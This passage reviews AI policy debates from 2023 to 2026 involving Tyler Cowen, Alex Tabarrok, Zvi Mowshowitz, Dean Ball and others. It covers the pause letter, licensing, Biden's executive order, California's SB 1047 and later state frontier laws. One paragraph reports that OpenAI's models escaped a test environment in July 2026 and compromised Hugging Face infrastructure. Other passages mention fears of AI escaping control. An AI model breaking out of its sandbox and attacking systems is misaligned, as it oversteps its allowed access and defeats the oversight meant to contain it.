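# Tyler Cowen and Marginal Revolution on AI regulation and governance policy

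## The two economists and their case against a pause in 2023

Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok are economists at George Mason University in Virginia. They write Marginal Revolution, a blog about economics, policy and much else, which since the spring of 2023 has regularly discussed what governments should do about artificial intelligence. Both distrust most proposals for new rules, but Cowen has written far more about AI policy than Tabarrok. The blog also often reprints passages from readers and other authors, which neither economist necessarily endorses.

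According to Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, Cowen also directs the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, and hosts the podcast *Conversations with Tyler*. He gives grants through the Emergent Ventures programme. In 2023 he was a columnist for Bloomberg Opinion, where much of his argument about AI policy first appeared. The blog linked to the columns, and local newspapers ran some of them. That spring the online magazine The Free Press reprinted one of his blog essays, and he later wrote for it.

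The dispute they joined was new. OpenAI had released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Some researchers feared that later systems would escape human control, and spoke of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do reliably what people intend. Governments had two familiar policy tools, licensing and liability. Under licensing, a developer needs official permission before building or releasing a model. Under liability, a developer needs no such permission but can be made to pay for any harm afterwards. Economists have long worried that licensing in particular leads to regulatory capture, in which firms bend a rule or an agency to their own advantage. A large company can afford a costly licence that might put a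 small rival out of business, so it has a reason to ask for licensing.

### The essay of 27 March

Cowen (2023) set out his position in a blog essay, "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history". He argues that Americans have lived in a bubble "outside of history" for his whole life, because their country dominated much of the world and kept them fairly safe, and because there was no truly radical technological change. In his view, AI is ending the technological calm, and American dominance may also end, depending on Ukraine and Taiwan. Cowen expects AI to do considerably more good than bad, though he grants that there will be a great deal of bad.

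Cowen also argues that nobody can foresee the long-run results of a radical technology, so nobody can foresee that AI will end in catastrophe. When the printing press was new, nobody had any real idea what it would do. It made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and perhaps contributed to the Wars of Religion. Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would still accept the press without hesitating, and he says the same of fire. He recommends "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is improbable.

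In Cowen's view, clever people come to think otherwise because destruction is easier to picture than how a complicated future would work. People who reason about the future from a blank slate therefore grow gloomier the longer they go on, and they mistake the argument for knowledge. He is criticizing LessWrong, the online forum where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others worked out much of the case for AI doom, and he makes fun of nine-part arguments that depend on concepts coined there eleven years before. He cites Friedrich Hayek and Karl Popper against them, since both doubted that anyone could predict or plan the course of a society.

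This uncertainty does not by itself settle policy, and Cowen himself raises the objection that someone with no idea whether a plane can land safely does not board it. He answers that the calm period is ending whatever anyone does about AI, so the question is whether people get something in return for the upheaval. He thinks AI offers them cheap intelligence, help against other existential risks, and perhaps a somewhat longer spell of American predominance. If America waits, he argues, it may face a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he sees no hope of an international agreement in a world that cannot revive the World Trade Organization. "We should take the plunge," he concludes. He still supports work on alignment, and had funded some of it through Emergent Ventures.

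To get from "nobody knows" to "go ahead", Cowen needs something like two forecasts, that the good will outweigh the bad and that a lead in AI will prolong American power. Anyone who takes his agnosticism seriously must give up knowing those things too. Even if a calm period is ending and the world is bound to change, it could still change quickly or slowly, with more testing or less. Perhaps the fairest reading is that he relies on a track record. General technologies have mostly done good in ways nobody foresaw, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to make an exception. This is a respectable argument, but it depends entirely on whether AI belongs in the same class as the printing press.

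### Three replies

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, answered the essay passage by passage and rejected its comparison of AI to the printing press. A press prints what people give it, whereas he expected AI to become an intelligence greater and faster than the human kind, able to copy itself and to pursue whatever goals somebody sets it. On that view, the danger does not depend on any elaborate story. Much more powerful things tend to take over from much less powerful ones, and only a narrow set of futures go well for humans, so ignorance about the details is no comfort. He replied to the plane analogy that if everybody must board one eventually, he would work on airline safety. If a race with China really does leave America no choice, he wanted the risk stated as a number, whatever it was, and not treated as zero because it is hard to define. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist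 and blogger, called the step from "we can't know" to "it will be fine" the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy.

Mowshowitz is right about the inference. But his own starting point also rests on assumptions, since whether "most" futures are bad depends on how one counts futures and on how well the builders can steer. Cowen takes his presumption from the history of tools, while Mowshowitz takes his from the history of the strong displacing the weak, and radical uncertainty gives no reason to prefer either. The two also agreed on several points. Mowshowitz shared Cowen's dislike of regulation in nearly every other field, thought the risks of GPT-4 itself acceptable, and had no hope of stopping its successor.

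The economics blogger Noah Smith (2023) liked the essay but rejected its picture of the past, because he thought radical technological change had been going on for over a decade. His objection doesn't weaken Cowen's case much. If Smith is right, Americans have had more practice at upheaval than Cowen allows, which if anything makes the plunge less frightening.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had debated Cowen at an Emergent Ventures conference and later worked at OpenAI, accepted most of Cowen's premises but reached a different conclusion. Cowen wanted historical reasoning, so in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* Aschenbrenner drew on the history of weapons. He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across the board, would be the most powerful weapon ever made, and that history showed America had to have it before China did. He also argued from the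 false alarms of the early Cold War that whoever builds such a weapon needs reliable control of it, which nobody yet knew how to get for AGI. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5 per cent over twenty years.

Aschenbrenner modelled his remedy on the response to Covid. The useful answer then was to speed up vaccines, as the American government did with Operation Warp Speed, and wear masks in the meantime, rather than lock down permanently or let the virus spread. For AI, he proposed a crash programme on alignment with the best machine-learning researchers and billions of dollars, which could come from private sources. Meanwhile, the leading laboratories would let independent auditors examine each powerful new model before release. If the auditors found that a model could, say, help build bioweapons or keep itself running on the internet, and it failed its safety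 checks, the laboratory would hold it back. He wanted the laboratories to agree to this among themselves, because he distrusted the officials who would write the rules.

He also disputed the claim that nobody can predict how AI will develop. A year earlier, when the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky had said that AGI might come soon, Cowen replied that such forecasts made his head hurt. But the people who had foreseen the rapid progress, several of whom now run AI companies, were the same people who worried about control. This is a fair objection to Cowen's agnosticism if it covers every forecast about AI. It proves less about catastrophe, since someone who is good at forecasting what models will be able to do may be poor at forecasting how a society full of them will behave. His response to Cowen does show that someone can believe in American leadership, distrust regulators and think a pause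 pointless, yet still want much more than simply going ahead.

According to Aschenbrenner, Cowen complained that Alexander and Mowshowitz had offered no historical analysis and had not dealt with China. The complaint was only partly fair, because Mowshowitz did discuss China and thought that declaring a race inevitable would make it faster and less safe.

### The pause letter

That same week, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers; failing that, governments should impose a moratorium. Elon Musk signed, as did many AI researchers. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Mowshowitz wrote that Cowen was "very opposed to a pause" and passed on every opposing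 voice he could find.

Cowen's own first answer was *The permanent pause?* (2023), on Marginal Revolution. The signers had asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Cowen says few people object to most of that, but he asks when regulation of even simpler things has worked so well. He also asks how long it would all take, and how the signers expect a Congress that struggles with the debt ceiling to manage it. He finds nothing in their proposals about hostile foreign powers or public choice, the branch of economics that treats politicians and officials as people with interests of their own. He recalls the Washington saying that nothing is so permanent as the temporary. He also doubts that safety testing can keep improving while progress stops, since the two may not be separable.

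A Bloomberg column followed on 3 April. In *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, Cowen (2023) argued that a slowdown would accomplish very little, while politicizing AI development, damaging national security and perhaps draining talent from some of America's most innovative companies. Even a voluntary pause, he argued, would attract attention from regulators and Congress, and possibly investigations. Unless it was clear what proof would be enough for work to resume, politicians could extend the delay indefinitely once the issue became partisan.

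The best of these objections is that the pause had no test for resuming, and free-market economists were not the only ones to raise it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, asked the signers when they would ever know that it was safe to continue, why they had picked six months, and whether their reasons would also have stopped the printing press. Aaronson said that one major human tragedy caused by a generative model could be enough to make him support a pause, while Cowen named no such trigger. Cowen's objection applies to a pause with no exit, but not to one tied to a stated test.

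The national security argument depends on an assumption about verification. The signers wanted every key developer included, so a pause that worked as they intended would not have given China a lead. Cowen's claim is that it could not work that way. Even Aschenbrenner agreed with him about the value of the six months, arguing that the laboratories would spend the time preparing a bigger training run and that a false alarm would make it harder to call a pause later, when one might be useful. A year later, in *The death of the AI safety movement?*, Cowen (2024) wrote that the call "was a bad idea, and got nowhere". Nobody paused, so his prediction that a temporary measure would become permanent was never tested.

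Cowen worried most about who would gain power. He discussed AI with the economist Russ Roberts in May, and the summary he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) describes him as finding the worriers too ready to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain. Weeks later, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong*, Cowen's reply, argues that the word "extinction" would move the subject from ordinary regulators to security officials. In his view, these officials put defeating foreign adversaries first and doubt that anyone would monitor China or Russia under a treaty. He thought that the more powerful AI sounded to them, the harder they would insist that America's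 be the strongest, so alarm would be a reason to speed up. He agreed with the officials about American dominance, and he faulted the signers for offering no recommendations.

In that June column he also says he does not think AI's current trajectory poses an extinction risk. This is a firmer position than he took in March, when he called the risk a distant possibility like any other and declined to argue about it.

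### Licensing and Biden's order

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators that government should license and test the most capable models, and many commentators immediately suspected an attempt at regulatory capture. In *AI #13*, Mowshowitz pointed out that this suspicion fitted the proposal badly, since Altman had asked for a threshold that would exempt small companies and open-source models. Mowshowitz still expected any actual law to favour insiders to some degree. In his column that month, Cowen argued in general terms that heavy regulation helps large, entrenched firms. By Mowshowitz's account, he mentioned AI only to note Altman's plea for small companies.

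Mowshowitz reports that Tabarrok wanted to see that "the AI baby is dangerous" before anybody strangled it in its crib. This follows the ordinary presumption in a free economy that one must show harm before restricting something. Mowshowitz replied that by the time the danger is plain, the baby will probably have left the crib, and that Tabarrok had not said what evidence would convince him while there was still time to act on it. The second objection is hard to answer, because a rule of waiting for evidence needs some account of what that evidence would look like.

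Cowen made his own case against licensing in a column dated 30 October 2023, which the Butler Eagle, a Pennsylvania newspaper, ran under the headline "New laws to regulate AI would be premature". In the version on Advisor Perspectives (2023), a site for financial advisers, President Biden is due to issue an executive order on AI "today"; the newspaper updated this to say he had issued it. The week before the column appeared, Cowen had spoken at a closed Senate forum convened by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and he repeats what he said there. In most of the column, he argues that government should be quicker to admit more skilled immigrants, fund science with less bureaucracy, grant permits for chip factories and approve drugs.

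In *New laws to regulate AI would be premature*, Cowen prefers what he calls a "modular" approach to regulation. If an AI gives medical advice, he thinks the bodies that already oversee medicine should deal with it, and that they should start revising their rules now, with more regulation in some places and less in others. He would not hold the company to malpractice law when the advice is wrong. He prefers "user beware", as with medical advice that people find through a search engine. This leaves much of the risk with the patient, though he admits that the question of liability needs more thought.

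He argues that AI services "as entities unto themselves" should for the moment face neither regulation nor licences. In his view, nobody can prove that a model will do no harm, or is very unlikely to, because the technology is so general and its uses are so hard to predict. Some of the harm will also be the fault of users. He says it would have been unwise to demand such proof of the printing press or of automation in their early days, and that licensing regimes tend to sink into political squabbling. The comparison with printing is stronger than he makes it, because England did license printing until 1695 and used the licences largely to control what people could read. But it has the same limit as in March, since nobody feared that a press would act on its own. He also argues against the strictest form of licensing. A duty to test only the few largest models, which is nearer to what Altman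 had proposed, does not require proof of harmlessness across every future use.

Cowen writes that general rules might be worth considering later, once people know what AI is best for, the industry has settled, the risks are better understood, and it is clear whether American companies have kept their lead over China's. Two weeks earlier he had made a similar argument about finance. Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had called a market crash caused by AI "nearly unavoidable" and wanted new rules, but Cowen (2023), in *Stop Worrying That AI Will Cause a Market Crash*, thought AI would probably make crashes less likely.

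Biden signed his order on 30 October. Scientific American's *Biden's Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start* called it the country's most far-reaching AI policy so far, but it imposed little on developers directly. A company had to report to the government if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, which no model had yet reached. The order contained no licensing or liability rules, and Mowshowitz, who read it through for *Reactions to the Executive Order*, found that much of the rest told agencies to write reports. Critics feared what the order would lead to. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that agencies could turn voluntary guidelines into de facto regulation.

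Cowen responded the next day in a single item of Marginal Revolution's *Tuesday assorted links* (2023). He linked to Thierer and other critics and agreed with their general perspective, but wondered whether they were overrating the order's legality and enforcement. Mowshowitz replied that the order contained nothing to enforce yet. Cowen also passed on a comment by Agustin Lebron, who thought the order would speed AI up because it imposed a duty to register rather than a cap, and advertised how important the government thought the technology was. Cowen's own remark does not go that far. His doubt about the order's force held up better than the critics' alarm, since President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before it became anything like a licensing regime.

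The British government held its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in the same week. Cowen mentions it in passing in his column, as part of a "flurry of activity". The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* reported that twenty-eight governments, including China's, signed a joint declaration there, and that eight leading laboratories agreed to give several governments early access to their models for testing. Cowen had said in March that no international cooperation was on the table. The summit showed that this claim was too sweeping, though the declaration fell far short of the verified limits on training that a pause would have needed.

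### After Altman's removal

On 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and early reports attributed this partly to disputes over safety. The next day, in *Sam Altman's Ouster and the AI Safety Debate*, Cowen (2023) returned to the question he had tried to set aside in March. He wrote that AI is no more dangerous than the other existential risks, such as supervolcanoes, asteroids and nuclear war, but conceded that not everyone would find this reassuring.

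The column, which Advisor Perspectives reprinted, contains his most direct case that AI makes the world safer on balance. He argues that humanity already faces serious dangers and needs better science to reduce them, and that strong AI is one way to get it. AI might help terrorists make a bioweapon, but the internet had already raised that worry, and AI may also help find the cures. He admits that nobody can measure whether total risk goes up or down, but he sides with "more intelligence and science rather than less". In his March essay, he had written that nobody was in a position to make this kind of bet about the long run.

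Cowen also objects to how pessimists frame the issue. They ask for a probability of doom, and once someone grants that it isn't zero, extreme caution seems to follow. Cowen wants people to think at the margin instead. He believes AI is not going to stop, and asks what we should do given that. His answer is to make AI better and safer. Aschenbrenner had asked him nearly the same question in the spring, and Cowen still had no programme to offer beyond encouraging the people already working on safety.

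He also says that the risk of doom does not show up in market prices and that pessimists seldom invest as if they believed in it. He adds that the case for doom lacks the large body of peer-reviewed research that supports the case for climate change, and suggests that in another context people might call it pseudo-science. The case for doom did lack such research in 2023, and a government that meant to halt a major industry would want more evidence. But the belief that AI lowers existential risk had no such research behind it either.

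## California's SB 1047 and the argument over state AI laws

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, dealt with catastrophes and left bias and misinformation to other bills. It listed the harms it meant to prevent: mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; and damage on the same scale from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human. Legislators amended the bill several times, so criticisms that were fair in April could be outdated by August.

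### The April text and Ball's email

The 16 April version of the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's October 2023 executive order, and any model likely to perform as well as one trained on that scale in 2024. It had no dollar threshold.

A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" before training began if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. Otherwise it had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, write a detailed safety plan and test the model after training. It also could not train or release the model if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. The developer had to certify either its grounds for the exemption or, once a year, its compliance with the rules, under penalty of perjury. The certificates would go to a new state office,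 the Frontier Model Division.

Readers of Marginal Revolution heard about the bill mainly from Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional* and by that autumn was a research fellow at Cowen's Mercatus Center. In February, Cowen linked to Ball's first attack on the bill. In April, he posted Ball's second as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, adding only a link to Ball's newsletter.

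Ball wrote that developers would have to "guarantee, with extensive documentation and under penalty of perjury," that their models had no hazardous capability. He thought this would be very hard for a general-purpose tool. Using GPT-4 to write a phishing email to a city's wastewater plant, for example, would quite possibly count as a hazardous capability, he thought. He asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had first had to promise, at the risk of jail, that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes. He also warned that the bill could make it nearly impossible to release the strongest models as open source, because developers would need to monitor users and be able to cut them off.

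Some of this does not match the April text of the bill. "Reasonably exclude" is a weaker standard than "guarantee", and developers did not have to seek the exemption. A developer who mistakenly claimed it in good faith could stay within the law by reporting the error within 30 days of the end of training and shutting the model down until the bill's other duties were met. A phishing email would matter only if the model had made it significantly easier to do $500 million of damage. GPT-4 was probably too small for the bill to cover. Ball also put the damage from a rogue model at "tens of millions", well below the bill's $500 million.

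The Apple comparison is better than it looks, because the April text fixed its measure of performance at 2024 levels. It would have covered smaller and smaller companies as computing got cheaper and training methods improved. Ball had made this point in February about Mistral, a French company less than a year old that he thought had fewer than fifty employees.

### What Cowen himself wrote

Cowen's own comment on the bill is half a sentence in a Bloomberg column, which The Irish Times ran as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024). He wrote there that May 2024 was the month "that the AI safety movement died". He called the hundreds of AI bills pending in the states the biggest current obstacles to AI development, citing "one in California that would require pre-approval for advanced systems". He did not name the bill, but he almost certainly meant SB 1047.

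This misdescribes SB 1047. Developers would have certified their own models and sent the paperwork to the state, without needing an official's approval to train or release them. Ball, who disliked the bill at least as much as Cowen did, conceded in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* that the Frontier Model Division would not "even have the authority to approve models". The bill combined self-certification with penalties, which is different from licensing. Cowen had objected to licensing in 2023 because nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is harmless. That objection applies somewhat to the exemption, but much less to a duty to take precautions.

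In the rest of the column, Cowen predicted that the rush of state bills would end in federal consolidation, as such rushes typically had, with coordinated rules that were not too onerous. He repeated his 2023 points about market prices and the lack of published research behind the case for doom. He argued that the way to get safe AI was to "forge ahead", release systems to users and fix problems case by case.

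Mowshowitz, in *AI #65*, thought Cowen had declared the AI safety movement dead at a terrible time, and reported that Cowen had not retracted any part of the claim. Cowen was more careful on his blog, where he wrote that safety work would continue but "AI safetyism" had peaked as an intellectual movement. That may have been true among intellectuals, but it was a poor guide to how legislators would vote. The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16.

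### Do regulators look for more to regulate?

Mowshowitz later said that both Cowen and Ball had warned that a new regulator will go looking for things to regulate. The warning fits Cowen's complaint that the signers of the pause letter had ignored the interests of politicians and officials, but Ball was the one who developed the argument.

He assumes that over ten or twenty years AI will threaten the incomes of well-connected groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that those groups will pressure regulators. He then imagines working at the Frontier Model Division in a world where the catastrophes never happen. The staff file certificates and wonder how to justify their budget. Meanwhile, parents are taking their children out of public schools to have AI teach them, which alarms the teachers' unions. The Division has no authority over schools, but it oversees the models used for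 the tutoring. So the staff revisit a developer's certificate, decide that its "reasonable" assurance is questionable, and write a stern letter or encourage a lawsuit. At the next session, grateful legislators give the office more staff and power.

Ball also found a gap in the bill that could allow this. An amendment had by then added a $100 million threshold for new models, but not for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The computing threshold could also be changed at will, and Ball saw no reason why the Division could not set it low enough to catch almost any model used in education or legal services.

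He understated his case in one respect. He describes the Division's formal job as putting paperwork in a filing cabinet, but under the April text a developer without an exemption had to implement the Division's relevant guidance, and its safety plan had to meet any further criteria in that guidance. This comes close to a power to make rules. The main limit was the definition of a hazardous capability. The definition's list began with weapons of mass destruction and ended with a catch-all for other threats of "comparable severity", so a union would have had trouble arguing that an AI tutor belonged on it.

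Ball and Mowshowitz had argued in February about how far to trust such limits. Mowshowitz accused Ball of reading the bill as if officials would enforce every clause to the letter and without common sense, which he said they rarely do. Ball answered in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* that he knew of no other practical way to read a proposed law, and that anyone who had tried to build a nuclear power plant in America knew that officials do enforce some laws as written. He also asked whose discretion would decide if enforcement were discretionary, since he expected both AI and the officials to become more political.

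Ball was also right that the bill imposed precautions before training. Mowshowitz had denied this, and Ball quoted the clause that did so. His argument about perjury was weaker. He wrote that any developer who was wrong about a model's safety risked four years in jail, though he admitted that perjury usually requires a knowing falsehood. Because he insisted on the bill's exact wording, he also had to consider its protections, which by April at least included the clause on good-faith errors.

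### The August text

The version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* that both houses passed at the end of August was milder. It covered a new model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for the result only if it spent more than $10 million on computing. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but apart from inflation adjustments, only a new law could change the dollar figures, which resolved the problem Ball had identified.

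It also created a gap in coverage. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, points out that as training becomes cheaper, a model is less likely to cost $100 million to train and so more likely to escape the rules. Better training methods might also produce a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations. The article treats the narrowing as a case of politics weakening a regulation.

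The exemption disappeared. A developer would now have to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law. It would have to publish its safety plan, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and follow it. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and from 2026 it would have to hire an outside auditor every year. A senior officer would still sign an annual statement of compliance, but no longer under penalty of perjury. The company would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

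The attorney general could sue for damages or ask a court to stop a dangerous practice. The largest fines were 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 per cent for a repeat offence. These fines applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. Employees and contractors could warn the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner about a dangerous model even if their company had broken no law, and the company could not silence or punish them.

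The August text replaced the Frontier Model Division with a nine-member board inside an existing agency. Kohler (2024) reports in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that some of the bill's supporters complained of a watered-down compromise. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill to the end, considered the worry about an overeager regulator moot. He was mostly right, since developers now only had to "consider" official guidance. But California elects its attorney general, and Ball's story about the teachers' unions works nearly as well with an ambitious attorney general as the main actor.

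In *In Support of SB 1047*, Aaronson argued that the bill "does remarkably little". He had just returned to academia after two years' leave at OpenAI, which opposed the bill. By his account, a company that spent more than $100 million on a model would have to notify the government and submit a safety plan. Its staff could raise concerns, and people harmed by its carelessness could sue, as they presumably could already. He agreed that AI rules belonged at the federal level but saw essentially no chance that Congress would act soon.

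His summary leaves out the annual audits and the requirement that large data centres check who was renting enough computing power to train a covered model. But it is much closer to the August text than claims that the bill would strangle an industry.

Aaronson could find only one reason for the fierce opposition, fear of a slippery slope, and he replied that the same argument would rule out any AI regulation. His reply doesn't fully answer Ball, who objected to a standing agency with authority over models but had argued for reporting requirements for frontier developers and safety standards in particular industries.

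On open source, the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. The August text required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled, which removed one of Ball's objections. But it still held the developer responsible for cheaply modified versions, and removing a model's safeguards is cheap once its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public. Aaronson wrote in reply to a reader that if someone could easily turn a published model into a tool for starting a pandemic, then stopping its publication was "the intended effect". Ball was right, then, that the bill could keep some open models off the market, but whether that was a defect depends on how dangerous those models would be.

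### The veto and the narrower laws

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but for different reasons from Cowen's. According to Fortune (2024), he objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them, and he wanted rules for AI in high-risk settings. *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047* quotes his warning that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

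Ball welcomed the veto but was not reassured by Newsom's message. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he noted that Newsom had signed seventeen other AI bills that session and had declared that California might regulate alone if Congress did nothing. Ball now worried about regulation by use. Would-be state contractors already had to document every use they made of generative AI, and he feared that governments would soon demand such paperwork for almost anything valuable. In his "modular" approach of 2023, Cowen saw regulation by use as the modest alternative to general rules for AI, but Ball thought it could easily become the heavier burden.

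Ball suggested breaking SB 1047 into pieces and considering audits, whistleblower protection and transparency separately. He had already spoken well of transparency about safety plans, calling it "just a good idea in general for the industry" on a podcast from Lawfare, a site on law and national security. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Ball wrote his share before taking a post in the White House.

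The states then passed much of what he had listed. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Ball supported it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027.

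So regulation has expanded in one sense, since three states had frontier laws less than two years after the veto. Cowen had expected Washington to sort out the rush of state bills, but the states legislated first. Ball's prediction, however, was about an agency stretching its mandate to please powerful groups. Legislatures imposed these duties in open votes, and the duties still concern the safety of the largest developers' models. It is also early to judge his prediction, since only one of the three laws is in force and he was thinking of a decade or two.

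A more immediate complaint is that the state laws do too little. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal security evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to European regulators. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasts that disclosure with recent assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events.

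## American leadership and informal oversight, 2025 to March 2026

While state legislators were drafting their frontier AI laws, economists and AI researchers were arguing about how fast AI would change the economy. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, a blog post of 3 February, Cowen (2025) accepted the average forecast of people in the field about how capable the models would become, but thought the economy would absorb them slowly.

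His first reason is the cost disease, which the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. When one industry becomes more productive and another does not, the second still has to pay competitive wages, so its prices rise and it takes a growing share of the economy. Government and the sectors it subsidizes already produce much of American output. Cowen expects them to adopt AI late or badly, and he suggests that doubters sit in on a Faculty Senate meeting.

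To illustrate the effect, suppose an economy has 100 workers. Half write software and half teach, each worker produces one unit a year, and people always want equal amounts of software and teaching. AI then makes the software writers ten times as productive but doesn't change teaching. About 9 people can now write all the software anyone wants, the other 91 teach, and output of each rises from 50 units to about 91. A tenfold improvement in half the economy has raised total output by 82 per cent. A second tenfold improvement adds only 9 per cent, because nearly everyone is already teaching. The example exaggerates the effect, because real people would buy more of whatever became cheap. It also assumes that AI cannot teach. If parents turned to AI tutors, as in Ball's story about the teachers' unions, teaching would become more productive too.

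Cowen adds that people become the bottleneck as AI improves. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the Food and Drug Administration would still approve drugs at its own pace. Where people and AI work together, the weakest member may set the standard for the whole team, and he expects that member to be the human soon enough. He notes that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread. He expects AI to spread faster, but American growth has stayed near 2 per cent a year through almost everything, and he guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. He says that compounding would make the world very different within a few decades, but growth of 2.5 per cent instead of 2 would leave the economy only about 16 per cent larger after thirty years.

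He draws no conclusion about AI regulation from any of this, and the argument does not obviously support his position. It is a stronger case for reforming the drug regulator than for leaving AI companies alone. If institutions are what hold growth back, delaying the next model by a few months would have little effect on growth. Slow adoption by hospitals and universities also does not mean that harm will come slowly, since a hacker can use a new model the day it appears.

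### Western models and the worth of a lead

Cowen still cares a lot about who builds the best models. According to TBPN Digest, he told the technology talk show TBPN in April 2025 that China's leading systems, DeepSeek and Manus, were based on American ones. He said Beijing could censor their answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, but could not remove the underlying Western reasoning without making them much stupider.

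Cowen explained the idea more fully in February, when Jake Sullivan and Jon Finer, former senior security officials under President Biden, interviewed him for *AI With a Western Soul (with Tyler Cowen)* (Sullivan and Finer, 2026). He told them that most of the good writing on the internet and in books comes from the West, so a model that learns from it resembles a centre-left American polymath. Although he is somewhat to the right of that himself, he called this arguably "the biggest soft power win in all of human history". Soft power is a country's ability to influence others by attraction instead of force. He admitted that it is hard to predict the overall effect of people in China taking their advice from such a model.

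If this is right, America gets much of its soft power whichever country is ahead, because a good Chinese model will carry the same influence. In the April interview Cowen said, "I would rather be an American paperclip than a Chinese paperclip." He was joking about a thought experiment in which an AI with a badly chosen goal turns everything, including people, into paperclips. But his theory implies that American and Chinese models would have much the same outlook. The real difference is who controls the models, since a government can use even a model trained on liberal ideas for illiberal purposes.

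Sullivan and Finer asked Cowen what a lead would be good for. He did not believe that AI would ever improve itself rapidly without people steering it. Some strategists expect such self-improvement to give the first country past a certain threshold a decisive advantage. Cowen thought that even a large American lead would last two or three years, during which the United States might feel sure of defending Taiwan. Then China would catch up, and both countries would be back where they started "at a higher level of destructiveness". He doubted that America could use the interval to sabotage Chinese AI, since China could disconnect its systems from global networks.

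This considerably weakens his 2023 case against a pause, which relied on the value of keeping ahead. He could answer that falling behind would do more harm than leading would do good. He told Sullivan and Finer that a Chinese edge would make him "extremely uncomfortable", and he expects China to act against Taiwan in some way, perhaps with a blockade. But that answer requires that China would make more use of a temporary lead than America would. It also supports staying level with China at least as well as it supports racing ahead.

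Export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines abroad, are the policy that follows most directly from wanting a lead. Cowen supported them when Washington imposed them, and in February 2026 he said he would keep them, though he expected their value to decay and thought that giving them up might not be "the end of the world". His view had hardly changed since April 2025, when, according to TBPN Digest, he saw little downside in trying them and assumed that China would eventually make competitive chips anyway. The technology analyst Ben Thompson had warned that cutting China off from Taiwan's chips would remove one of its reasons not to attack the island. Cowen called this "not impossible" but did not think it was decisive. On his own premises the risk deserves more weight, because if the controls gain only a few years, even a small increase in the chance of a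 war over Taiwan could outweigh that benefit.

TBPN Digest also reports that he said winning the AI race requires free trade in AI inputs. He was discussing tariffs, so he presumably meant imports for American data centres rather than the exports to China that the controls restrict.

### Washington in 2025

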